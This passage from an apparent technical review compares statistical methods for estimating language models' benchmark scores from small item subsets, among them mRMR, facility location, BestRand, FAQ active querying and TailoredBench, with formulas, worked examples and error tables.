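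They tested this on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six from a smaller version of HELM. They used 15, 30 or 50 source models, chosen to cover the range of scores, and subsets of 5%, 10% or 15% of the items. With 30 source models, mRMR with kernel ridge regression had the lowest errors and the best rankings, including for the 5% subsets. The next table gives their figures for 10% subsets of the seven leaderboard benchmarks. Errors are root-mean-square, in points, which gives extra weight to large misses.

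| Method | Error, similar models | Kendall's τ, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's τ, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge regression | 2.3 | 0.80 | 11.2 | 0.60 |
| Item response theory averaged with clusters | 2.4 | 0.80 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 0.74 | 11.7 | 0.69 |
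| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| Random items, corrected prediction (AIPW) | 3.0 | 0.77 | 3.6 | 0.77 |

Selection therefore matters somewhat for similar models. With the same kind of regression, the mRMR items had an error 16% lower than the best of 10,000 random subsets. However, a 10% subset of MMLU-Pro still has about 1,200 items. A plain average of the mRMR items ranked models about as well as the regression did, so the regression mainly improves the estimated scores.

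The method does poorly with only 15 source models. Bowyer and colleagues found that item response theory was then the best choice for low errors, although it ranked models less well. This is probably because useless items can look informative by chance when there are so few models. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of solving an item, whatever its ability. If 15 models are divided into strong and weak, there is a 0.37% chance that the item's results match that division for at least 13 of them. About 37 of 10,000 such items would pass this test. With 30 models and the same proportion of matches, at least 26, the expected number is 0.3.

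Testing on a new developer's models added little error. When Bowyer and colleagues left a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the source models and then tested on that family, the error stayed at 1.9 points. The error was larger when the tested models were stronger than the source models. The right-hand columns of the table use the weakest half of the models as source models and the top 30% as test models, as Zhang and colleagues did. With mRMR, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 8% to 24%, compared with 12% for a plain average of random items. Even when the source models came from the entire bottom 70%, leaving no gap between them and the tested models, the error was 8.6 points.

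mRMR favours items of medium difficulty, and a stronger model may solve nearly all of them. Changing the scoring rule can shift difficulty in a similar way. On four coding benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues chose items using the success rate of single attempts, then predicted how often models would succeed at least once in up to 64 attempts. An item that a model solves on 5% of attempts is hard under the first rule, but the model has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Subsets chosen by clustering, which represent the whole range of difficulty, predicted these scores better than mRMR for subsets of 10% and 15%.

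Bowyer and colleagues prove no bound on the error, and they advise against using their subsets to test models that are much stronger or weaker than the source models.

### More information about earlier models

EssenceBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is an attempt to extract more information from earlier models' answers. It reportedly compresses benchmarks up to 200-fold, which would leave 50 of 10,000 items. A compression ratio alone doesn't limit the error for a new model, because 50 items drawn at random would compress the benchmark just as much.

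*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of source models. A new benchmark may have results from only ten models, and ten right-or-wrong answers describe an item poorly. The paper's method, RepCore, also uses the source models' hidden states, which are the internal lists of numbers from which a model computes its output. RepCore reduces each source model's final hidden state for an item to 32 numbers, using a small network trained to predict whether the model's answer was right. It then averages these numbers over the source models, groups similar items and picks one from each group. The tested model only has to answer the chosen items, so its hidden states can stay private.

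With ten source models and 50 items, the average errors on three benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | RepCore | Item response theory averaged with clusters | Random items | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (images and text) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

RepCore ranked models best on all three at this size, but its errors were about as large as item response theory's. The source and test models came from random splits, so these results don't show how well it would work on stronger models. Hidden states may show why an item was hard for earlier models, but it may be hard for a stronger model for different reasons, or not hard at all.

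*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require a complete score matrix. Its method represents each model by a short list of numbers computed from the content of its stored responses, and the models need not have answered the same items. An evaluator can therefore use old, partial test runs that the other methods would have to discard. A theorem in the paper shows that the method needs no more queries than methods that use only responses to shared items. This result compares the method with other predictors but does not bound the error in a new model's score.

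The one method that beat a plain random average on stronger models in both comparisons was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an older statistical technique that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted to benchmarks. It uses the mixture assumption but corrects for its errors. The evaluator runs the new model on n random items and fits its answers as a weighted sum of the source models' answers to the same items. This gives a prediction for every item in the suite. The estimate is

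A + ((N − n)/N) · (R − C),

where A is the model's actual average on the random items, C is the average prediction for those items, and R is the average prediction for the rest. If a model solves 70% of 100 random items from a suite of 1,000, and the predictions average 70% on those items and 72% on the others, the sample was slightly too hard and the estimate rises to 71.8%. If the source models are no help, the predictions will be about the same everywhere and the estimate stays close to the plain average.

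AIPW is a consistent estimator, so its error shrinks towards zero as the random sample grows, even if the new model is nothing like a mixture of the earlier ones. How much it improves on the plain average depends on the source models. In a large suite, it can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore cut the variance by at most 25% and the typical error by at most 13%. On the stronger models, Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by an average of 12.6% with 50 items. With 200 items the reduction was 2.3%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from the random sample.

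## Subsets chosen from question text or by screening random draws

A newly released benchmark has no matrix of earlier answers, and running several models on the whole suite to create one uses much of the compute the subset was meant to save. An evaluator can instead choose items from their text alone, or draw many random subsets and use a few models to screen out the unrepresentative ones.

### Covering the text of a suite

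Yao and colleagues join each prompt to its reference answer, tests or scoring constraints, where the benchmark supplies them. A language model converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity w(i, j) of two items is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, with negative values set to zero. Facility location, a standard method for placing warehouses near customers, then measures how well a subset A covers the suite:

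f(A) = the sum over all items i of the largest w(i, j) for any j in A.

A greedy algorithm builds the subset one item at a time, always adding the item that raises f the most. Suppose a suite has four items, where a and b have a similarity of 0.9, c and d have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. Choosing a first gives f a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1, which ties with b for the highest. Adding b would then raise f by only 0.1, while adding c raises it by 1.6, so the algorithm picks c.

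The more items a subset already has, the less any further item can add to f. Functions with this property are called submodular, and a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy subset reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest value possible for a subset of its size. The guarantee applies only to f, the similarity between texts, and not to any model's score.

Yao and colleagues set the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero, so that one large benchmark could not crowd out the others. They also kept only the highest similarities for each item, because otherwise a few well-placed items cover almost everything and later choices hardly matter. They used the scores of 12 models to tune how many similarities to keep, so their experiments did depend on some model answers.

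### From coverage to scores

To turn coverage into a bound on score error, we need a premise about models: that they score similarly on items with similar text. One way to state it is that, for every model m in the class and every pair of items,

|s(m, i) − s(m, j)| ≤ L · (1 − w(i, j)),

where L is a constant. If each chosen item gets a weight equal to the number of items it represents, adding up these differences gives

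|E(m) − F(m)| ≤ L · (1 − f(A)/N).

With L = 1 and an average similarity f(A)/N of 0.9, every model's estimate would be within 10 points of its full score. But if the best possible subset has an average similarity of 0.9, the 63% guarantee alone ensures only 0.57 for the greedy subset, which allows an error of 43 points.

The premise is also very hard to satisfy when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If two items have a similarity of 0.95 and any model in the class solves one but not the other, L must be at least 20, which makes the bound useless. Changing a single number in an arithmetic problem can make it much harder or easier. Yao and colleagues also used text similarity to rank their benchmarks by how much each adds to those already chosen. MMLU ranked first, and MMLU-Pro ranked 25th out of 35 because its text overlaps so much with MMLU's, even though it was designed to be harder.

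*Random Is Almost Enough?* tests facility location on 12 benchmarks separately, with subsets of 2% to 50% of the items. The average error was 5.1 points, compared with 2.9 for random subsets of the same size. Three other text-only methods had average errors between 5.6 and 5.8 points. A likely reason for the larger errors is that the estimate is a plain average of the chosen items. An item that represents 500 similar questions counts the same as one that represents 20, so unusual questions have too much influence.

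This test differed from Yao and colleagues' method because it used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an older model, and didn't need to spread the items over several benchmarks. But it still shows that choosing items by text similarity can work worse than choosing them at random.

### Results on 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues tested subsets of 70 to 200 of their 61,498 prompts. They split their 18 frontier models into three groups of six and tested on each group in turn, with the other 12 models available for tuning. They estimated each benchmark's score as the average over its chosen items, and the overall score as the average of these estimates across benchmarks with at least one chosen item. They also grouped the benchmarks into five capabilities (tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics) and measured the error in each. The table gives mean relative errors.

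| Method | Overall, 80 items | By capability, 80 items | Overall, 200 items | By capability, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 8.4% | 21.3% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Facility location on text | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Clusters of similar texts | 8.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Clusters from item response theory | 11.8% | 19.9% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Diverse texts (a determinantal point process) | 6.0% | 24.4% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
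| Hardest items | 69.3% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

Facility location had the lowest error in three of the four columns. For the overall score with 200 items, a method that favours texts unlike one another did slightly better, but its error by capability was 20.2%, worse than random selection.

The two figures can differ this much because errors in separate capabilities cancel in the average. Suppose a model's full score is 60% in both coding and mathematics, and the subset gives 72% and 48%. The average is still 60%, but each capability score has a relative error of 20%. A developer using this subset to check whether training has harmed the model's mathematics would get the wrong answer.

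Facility location also benefits from errors cancelling out. For a model with a full score of 60%, its overall error of 5.3% is about three points, and its capability error of 11.3% is about seven. With 80 items for 35 benchmarks, most benchmarks have only two or three items, far too few to give a useful score for each benchmark.

The comparison with random selection may overstate the benefit of facility location. The paper doesn't specify how the random items were drawn. If they were drawn uniformly from all prompts, 42% came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro on average, and about nine in ten draws of 200 items included nothing from any given 30-problem contest. That would explain why the random error hardly fell between 80 and 200 items. If an evaluator spread 200 random items evenly over the 35 benchmarks, the average error would be at most about 2.8 points, or 4.7% of the score for a model that scores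 60%. That is no worse than the error with facility location. For 80 items the same calculation gives a limit of 7.4%, so text selection may still help with the smallest subsets. Facility location also beat random selection when Yao and colleagues allowed similarities across benchmarks, so respecting benchmark boundaries doesn't account for the whole gain.

With so few models, facility location did work better with text embeddings than with item response theory. With 80 items, replacing the text embeddings with ones fitted to the models' answers raised overall error from 5.0% to 14.1%. The fitted similarities were unstable. When Yao and colleagues refitted them on a different set of 12 models, the correlation between the old and new values averaged only 0.30 on one benchmark, though it reached 0.92 on others.

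### Farthest-first selection

Another way to cover a collection is to start with its most unusual member and repeatedly add the one farthest from everything chosen so far. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, study this farthest-first rule for choosing whole datasets rather than single questions. They describe each dataset by p numbers and assume a model's performance is a random function that varies smoothly with those numbers (a Gaussian process). This is a probabilistic version of the premise that models score similarly on similar texts.

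Under this assumption, they bound the error of predicting a model's performance on all the datasets from its results on the first t − 1 chosen ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error is at most

β · (C · 2Δ/((t − 1)^(1/p) − 1) + σ²),

where Δ is the largest distance between two datasets, σ² is the noise in the results, C converts distance into dissimilarity, and β grows slowly with t and the number of datasets. The fraction limits how far any dataset can be from its nearest chosen one. That distance can never exceed Δ, so the fraction tells us something new only when t − 1 is greater than 3^p. With five numbers per dataset, this takes 244 chosen datasets, and the largest collection in the paper has 112.

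Another theorem shows that the chance of ordering two models wrongly on a dataset shrinks exponentially as the predicted gap between them grows relative to the uncertainty. Both results apply to the Gaussian process's predictions, but the experiments average each model's rank over the chosen datasets instead.

In those experiments, five of 112 time-series datasets were enough for a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking of 35 methods. For nine recommender systems on 30 datasets, random selection preserved the order best. Gusev and Zaytsev then simulated benchmarks in which they controlled how well the description of a dataset matched what determined the rankings. With a good description, a model's average rank was off by 1.1 places under farthest-first selection and 2.1 under random selection. When the description was mostly noise, the errors were 2.05 and 2.2 places.

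So the gain depends mainly on how each item is described, and its wording is only one option. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes items on cognitive scales, which may better reflect what makes a question hard.

### Why one unlucky draw is bad for many models

Random selection needs no such premise, but a single draw can go badly. *Random Is Almost Enough?* analyses how this affects a group of M models that all answer the same k random items. If the scores of model m vary over the suite with variance σ², the standard deviation of its error is c(k) · σ, where

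c(k) = √((N − k)/(k · (N − 1))).

For 100 items from a suite of 10,000 and a model that solves half of them, this is 5 points.

Now average the errors of all M models. This average, the common shift, is positive if the subset is easier than the suite and negative if it is harder. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the models' errors, divided by M². There are M variances of c(k)²σ². If ρ is the correlation between two models' scores over the items, there are also M(M − 1) covariances of ρ · c(k)²σ². The standard deviation of the common shift, written s, is therefore

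s = c(k) · σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If the models' successes were unrelated, ρ would be zero, and the common shift for 100 models in the example would be 0.5 points. With ρ = 0.3 it is 2.8 points, and adding more models can't bring it below 2.7. Models that tend to miss the same questions all score lower when a draw contains too many of those questions. The paper attributes this correlation to shared designs, overlapping training data, and training on one another's outputs.

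The average absolute error over the models is at least the size of the common shift, so a draw with a large shift is always bad. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the most common average error is about 3.5 points, but at least 7% of draws have an average error above 5 points. An evaluator who used one such draw for years would misjudge nearly every model in the same direction. The order of the models is less affected, because the common shift cancels when models are compared.

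### Screening the draws

BestRand, the method in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tries to avoid draws with a large common shift. It uses a few earlier models, called probes, to check whether a subset is unusually easy or hard:

1. Draw a random pool of 4k items and run five probes on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of k items from the pool. For each, calculate the probes' average scores and add up the squared differences from their averages on the pool.
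4. Keep the subset with the smallest total, and score every new model by its plain average on those items.

Step 3 reuses the probes' stored answers, so the search needs no further model runs. To select 100 items from a suite of 10,000, the probes answer 400 questions each, or 2,000 in total, compared with 50,000 if they were run on the whole suite.

How much this helps depends on how well the probes' answers predict an item's average difficulty for all the models. If the answers explain a share R² of the variance in that difficulty, perfect matching would reduce the common shift from s to √(1 − R²) · s, which is half of s when R² = 0.75. The pool also limits the reduction, because it is itself a random sample and may be too easy or too hard. A pool of 4k items from a large suite has a common shift of about half of s, so even perfect probes could not remove more than about half of the subset's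 shift.

The formula for s is exact if σ² is an average over the models and ρ is an average over pairs of models. The other results are approximations that treat the errors as normally distributed, which requires both the subset and the rest of the suite to be large. They also assume that all models have the same variance and all pairs the same correlation, although a model with a full score of 90% has a variance of 0.09 and one at 50% has 0.25. The result for the most common error assumes a very large number of models. The theorem about screening compares subsets with the whole suite rather than a pool, and its reduction in the common shift holds only if the errors are modeled as normally distributed.

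### How well screening works

The experiments cover 44 text, 16 multimodal and 10 agent benchmarks. Each method had answers from only five earlier models and was tested on at most 20 other models per benchmark. The table shows average errors, in points, on the text benchmarks.

| Share of items kept | Random | BestRand | ZipBench | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 6.48 | 7.45 | 7.68 |
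| 5% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 4.35 | 4.94 | 7.23 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 3.26 | 6.78 |
| 15% | 2.51 | 2.09 | 2.40 | 2.56 | 6.32 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 6.41 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.45 | 4.72 |

BestRand had the lowest error at every size. On the multimodal benchmarks, it reduced the error at 5% from 4.30 to 3.83 points, though ZipBench was slightly better at 2%. The comparison used five earlier models, far fewer than tinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points originally used. In a separate test with hundreds or thousands of earlier models, the best methods that learn from past answers did about as well as BestRand.

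Screening reduced the variation between draws proportionally more than the average error, but the benefit differed widely between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it lowered the average error at 5% from 5.1 to 3.9 points and the standard deviation between draws from 2.2 to 1.1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average error fell only from 6.9 to 6.6 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.4.

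Screening barely improved rankings. The average rank correlation on text benchmarks was 0.922 with screening and 0.921 without. This fits the theory, since screening mainly removes a shift that affects all models alike.

With 5% of the items, BestRand's average error on text benchmarks is about what a random sample of 6.8% would give. But BestRand also needs the probes' answers on the pool, which contains 20% of the suite, so running five probes takes as many answers as one full evaluation. Unless the probes' answers already exist, a larger random sample requires fewer answers in total for anyone who plans to test fewer than about 57 models.

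BestRand scores new models with a plain average, so it should lose less accuracy than a fitted formula when new models differ from earlier ones. The next table gives errors for subsets containing 20% of the questions. In the first column of figures, the earlier models came from the weakest 75% and the tested models were the strongest 25%.

| Method | Stronger models | New model families | Later models |
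|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| BestRand | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| ZipBench | 2.43 | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.46 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 5.63 | 7.26 | 8.23 |

Every method that learned from past answers, apart from BestRand, did worse than random selection. The paper reports that BestRand reduced errors under such shifts by 21.8% relative to an average of three competing methods. Compared with random selection alone, the reduction was 13%.

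Screening also preserves a version of the uniform guarantee for a list of K models fixed before the draw. Each of the 128 candidates is, taken by itself, a uniform random subset of the suite. The union bound can therefore cover all the candidates at once, and whichever one the probes select will be accurate for every model on the list if

k ≥ ln(2 · 128 · K/δ)/(2ε²).

For 100 models, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, this requires 2,630 items instead of 1,659. The guarantee holds even if the probes are useless. Facility location has no equivalent guarantee, because it selects items without any random draw. Any bound on its error must rest on an assumption about how models respond to similar text.

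## Random selection with an error bar for each model

An evaluator who doesn't need one subset for all models can draw new items at random for each model and report an interval for its full score. This guarantee is weaker than a uniform one, but it requires no assumptions about how models answer. With the right correction, it holds even when the evaluator uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next item.

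### A fixed suite and a random draw

Finite-population inference treats a model's N item scores as fixed numbers that the evaluator hasn't seen yet. Only the draw of items is random. If an evaluator draws n items uniformly without replacement and the model solves a share p of them, an approximate 95% interval for the full score is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n · (1 − n/N)).

For a model that solves 60% of 300 items from a suite of 12,000, the interval extends 5.5 points either way. Halving the interval's width takes almost four times as many items.

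Many of those queries add little information, because past results already show that nearly every competent model solves the item. The evaluator could instead choose items based on the model's own answers, but a plain average can then be misleading. Suppose the evaluator asks a harder question after each right answer and an easier one after each wrong answer. Strong and weak models will then both solve about half of their questions.

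Importance sampling corrects for unequal chances of selection. Researchers working on active testing and active inference developed such corrections for settings where each label is expensive. In sequential active inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, the evaluator goes through the items in a fixed order, decides at random whether to label each one, and cannot return to a skipped item. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), the method of Wu and colleagues, instead picks each question from the whole suite.

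### Predictions from past results

FAQ starts from the score matrix of past models, which may have gaps. Each past model gets a list of numbers u and each item a list v, and the predicted chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−u · v)).

The fitting procedure picks the lists that make the recorded answers most likely, with a penalty on large entries. The main experiments tested lists of 8 to 64 numbers.

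The item lists then stay fixed. A new model starts with the average list of the past models and a measure of how much those models varied. After each answer, FAQ adjusts the new model's list, making a larger change if the answer was unexpected. The predictions are similar to those in *tinyBenchmarks*, where they provide most of the estimated score, but FAQ also corrects them.

### The estimate and why it stays unbiased

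At the start of each round, FAQ has a prediction p(j) and a selection probability q(j) for every item j. It draws one item, i, and observes the model's score z(i). The estimate from that round is

φ = (1/N) · [p(1) + … + p(N)] + (z(i) − p(i))/(N · q(i)).

The first part is the predicted full score. The second is the prediction's error on the drawn item, divided by the chance of drawing it. FAQ's final estimate is the average of φ over all n rounds.

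To see that φ is unbiased, average the second part over the possible draws:

the sum over j of q(j) · (z(j) − p(j))/(N · q(j)) = (1/N) · [the sum of z(j) − p(j)].

Adding the predicted full score cancels the predictions and leaves the true full score. Earlier answers may have influenced p and q, but both are fixed before the round's draw, so the calculation holds whatever those answers were. It requires that every item has a positive chance of selection and that the model doesn't change in response to the questions.

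This example shows one update on an invented suite of five items. FAQ describes the tested model by a single ability, currently estimated at 1 with a variance of 0.25. Items 1 and 2 have v = 2.197, and item 3 has v = 1.386. Items 4 and 5 have v = 0 because past models' answers to them were unrelated to ability. The selection probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

| Item | Prediction | Selection probability | Actual score | Round's estimate if drawn |
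|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.080 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.120 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.320 |

The predicted full score is 0.72 and the true one is 0.6. Weighting the last column by the selection probabilities gives exactly 0.6.

Suppose FAQ draws item 3. The correction is (0 − 0.8)/(5 · 0.2) = −0.8, so the round's estimate is −0.08. No model can have such a score, but the value is only one term in an average over many rounds. FAQ then updates the ability:

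new variance = 1/(1/0.25 + 0.8 · 0.2 · 1.386²) = 0.232

new ability = 1 + 0.232 · (0 − 0.8) · 1.386 = 0.743.

The predictions fall to 0.84 for items 1 and 2 and to 0.74 for item 3, while items 4 and 5 stay at 0.5. The predicted full score is now 0.68. Item 4 has a selection probability of 0.229. If it is drawn next, the round's estimate is 1.118 and the average of the two rounds is 0.52.

### Which items to favour

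The square-root rule comes from an idealized case in which the predicted probabilities are exactly right and the answers are independent. The variance of one round is then

(1/N²) · [the sum of p(j)(1 − p(j))/q(j)],

and it is smallest when q(j) is proportional to √(p(j)(1 − p(j))). An item that the model has an even chance of solving is about five times as likely to be drawn as one it has a 99% chance of solving.

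In a large suite with half the items of each kind, a plain average of uniform draws has a variance of 0.19 per draw. Correcting the predictions with uniform draws reduces this to 0.13, and choosing items by the square-root rule instead of uniformly reduces it further to 0.09. Here, using predictions reduces the variance somewhat more than changing how items are chosen.

Sensitivity and the square-root rule favor different items. If almost every model solves an item but it is one strong model's only error, its sensitivity is 1, the highest possible, because a coreset has to work for that model too. The square-root rule depends only on the model being tested, so FAQ will rarely ask the item if that model has a 99% chance of solving it. Underestimating an item's sensitivity can void the coreset guarantee for a model, whereas a wrong prediction in FAQ makes the estimate vary more but leaves it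 unbiased.

At the start of a run, FAQ has little data on the tested model, so the square-root rule may rely on bad predictions. FAQ therefore begins by favouring items whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the full score. In the five-item example, this reduction is zero for items 4 and 5 because their answers give no information about ability, although the square-root rule favours them. Over the run, FAQ shifts from this criterion to the square-root rule. It also mixes in some uniform sampling, so every item keeps at least a fixed fraction τ of the chance it would have if all items were equally likely. The researchers found that 5% was a good default for τ.

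### Gains and measured coverage

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date, fitted the predictions to the older half and tested on the newer half. They used two suites, MMLU-Pro and a combination of five benchmarks with 9,574 questions. For each test model, they ran FAQ 100 times at each of ten sample sizes, from 2.5% to 25% of the suite.

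FAQ's gain is measured by its effective sample size, the number of uniform draws that would give an equally narrow interval. When every older model had a score on every question, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times its actual number of queries. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 queries gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniform draws would give.

However, the uniform baseline is weaker than the plain average that most evaluators would use. It includes each question separately with probability n/N, then divides the number of right answers by the planned n, whatever number it actually drew. A draw with 10% too many questions therefore gives an estimate about 10% too high. Ignoring the correction for the size of the suite, this baseline has a variance of F/n for a model with full score F, while a plain average of exactly n questions has a variance of F(1 − F)/n. A fivefold gain over the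 baseline is therefore only threefold over the plain average for a model that scores 40%, and twofold for one that scores 60%. Wu and colleagues also compared FAQ with methods that use each question's past success rate. For each budget, they picked the best version of these methods after seeing the test results. FAQ's effective sample size was still 1.8 to 2.4 times as large as that of the best version.

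Coverage was close to the intended 95%. It fell short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and it didn't depend systematically on a model's release date or accuracy. With the Qwen2.5 family removed from the past results and used for testing, the gain over the baseline fell to between 2.5 and 3.6, but coverage stayed within 0.6 percentage points of 95%. The gain was 2.6 for the quarter of models that were hardest to predict and 5.4 for the easiest quarter, while coverage was almost the same for both. Poor predictions therefore made FAQ's estimates less precise, whereas in the comparison of 11 methods they made the regressions' scores badly wrong.

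FAQ still did much better than the competing methods when only 12% of the past score matrix was available. For GPQA, the researchers also tried FAQ with no past results on the benchmark itself, predicting from the most similar MMLU-Pro questions instead. The gain in that test was at most 1.32.

Adapting items to each model also makes comparisons between models less precise. The sampling errors no longer cancel as they do when both models answer the same items, so if each model's score has an error bar of ±2 points, the difference between the scores has an error bar of about ±2.8 points.

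### Limits of the interval

The estimate is unbiased for any number of queries, but the 95% coverage is only asymptotic, and the theorem gives no bound on the error at a particular budget. Wu and colleagues note that a simple bound for a finite number of queries is useless here. With τ at 5%, an item's chance may be as low as one twentieth of the uniform chance, so a single correction can be as large as 20 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 1,200 queries, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for draws that depend on earlier ones, gives an interval with a half-width of

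20 · √(2 · ln(40)/1,200) ≈ 1.57,

which is wider than the whole scale. For a plain average of 1,200 uniform draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.9 points. Sharper bounds for FAQ may exist, but for now an evaluator who needs a guarantee at a fixed budget is better off with uniform sampling.

Even the approximate coverage holds only if the evaluator sets the number of queries in advance. Suppose an evaluator draws items uniformly and stops as soon as the interval looks narrow. A model with a full score of 95% has a 36% chance of solving its first 20 items. If it does, the usual formula gives a zero-width interval at 100%, and the evaluator stops with the wrong score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, and combines them with predictions from past models.

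FAQ also treats each answer as fixed, although a model may pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed budget between different tasks and repeated runs, and uses the disagreement between runs to bound the error. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform sampling in 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

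Ling and colleagues warn that adaptive estimates become unstable when a few items get very large weights. They advise evaluators to record every selection. If repeated runs give conflicting estimates, evaluators should recalibrate, sample more uniformly or run the whole benchmark.

### Sampling without replacement

FAQ can select the same question twice. With uniform probabilities and a budget of 25% of the suite, about 12% of the queries would be repeats, and unequal probabilities make repeats more common. Sequential active inference never repeats a question. In one comparison using the same predictions, its intervals were wider than FAQ's at small budgets but narrower at larger ones.

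Excluding the items already asked biases the estimate, because the remaining items then have a higher chance of being selected than the chances used in the correction. When Wu and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Pro, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, change the estimator to fit. Each round's estimate becomes

φ = (1/N) · [known scores + predictions for the other items] + (z(i) − p(i))/(N · q(i)),

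where q now gives probabilities over the remaining items only. In the second round of the five-item example, the known score of 0 for item 3 replaces its prediction of 0.74. This lowers the first part from 0.68 to 0.53, and the selection probabilities are spread over the other four items. The estimate is again unbiased for any number of queries. The researchers also add a correction to the estimated variance, which was sometimes too small.

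On both language-model suites, the new version was consistently more efficient than the old one. It also beat uniform sampling with the same predictions at every budget, but it did worse than uniform sampling when its predictions weren't updated during the run. Most of the other tests didn't involve benchmarks, and in those adaptivity sometimes hurt. On a survey about online scams and a data set of possible HIV drugs, the method did worse than the uniform baseline at every budget. In both cases the first update tended to make the predictions worse.

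Coverage can also fall far below the nominal level when events are rare. In a set of 142,404 card transactions, only 223 were fraudulent, and the initial predictions gave 39 of these frauds a probability below 1%. With a budget of 2.5%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 64.6% of runs, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that many runs missed the unexpected frauds, which made both the estimated rate and its standard error too small. A safety suite on which a model rarely fails poses the same problem.

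### A tailored subset without random selection

Other methods adapt the items to each model but don't draw them at random with known probabilities. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents TailoredBench, which first gives every model the same ten items. It compares the model's answers with those of the source models and keeps the most similar source models (40 on GSM8K). It then clusters the whole suite using only these source models' answers and adds a representative item from each new cluster.

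TailoredBench estimates the full score by predicting the model's result on every item it didn't ask. If x is the representative of a cluster and y is another item in it, the prediction is

(score on x + 0.5) · (A(y) + 0.5)/(A(x) + 0.5) − 0.5,

where A is the average score of the selected source models. If they average 0.8 on x and 0.6 on y, and the new model solves x, the prediction for y is 0.77.

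With 20 to 40 items, TailoredBench's average error over five benchmarks was 31.4% lower than that of the best competing method. On HellaSwag, TailoredBench lost its advantage over item response theory as the subsets grew. The table gives average errors in points.

| Items | TailoredBench | Item response theory averaged with clusters | Anchor Points | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
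| 100 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 150 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

As in the RepCore experiments, the source and test models came from random splits. In a separate test on Llama models, the average error was 2.2 points when the source models included other Llama models and 3.1 when they didn't.

TailoredBench gives no error bar, and an evaluator can't obtain one by weighting the items afterwards. The clustering chooses items based on how the source models answered them, so many items have an unknown chance of selection, and for some it may be zero. Any two models are also guaranteed to share only the ten initial items, so a two-point difference between their scores could come from the different items or from the different source models used in their predictions.

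### Measuring ability instead of the full score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from computerized school tests. It fits the two-parameter item response model to the answers of 102 earlier models, separately for each benchmark. Every new model gets the same first item. After each answer, the method re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that ability. As in metabench, this favours items that separate models sharply at that level.

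The result is an ability, not an estimate of the full score. Two models that solve equally many items across the whole suite can have different abilities, because the formula gives more weight to items that separate models sharply. The method also tends to avoid items with wrong answer keys, which usually separate models poorly. In 100 items from MMLU, it picked an average of 0.01 mislabeled items, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Avoiding these items may give a better measure of ability, but the full score includes them.

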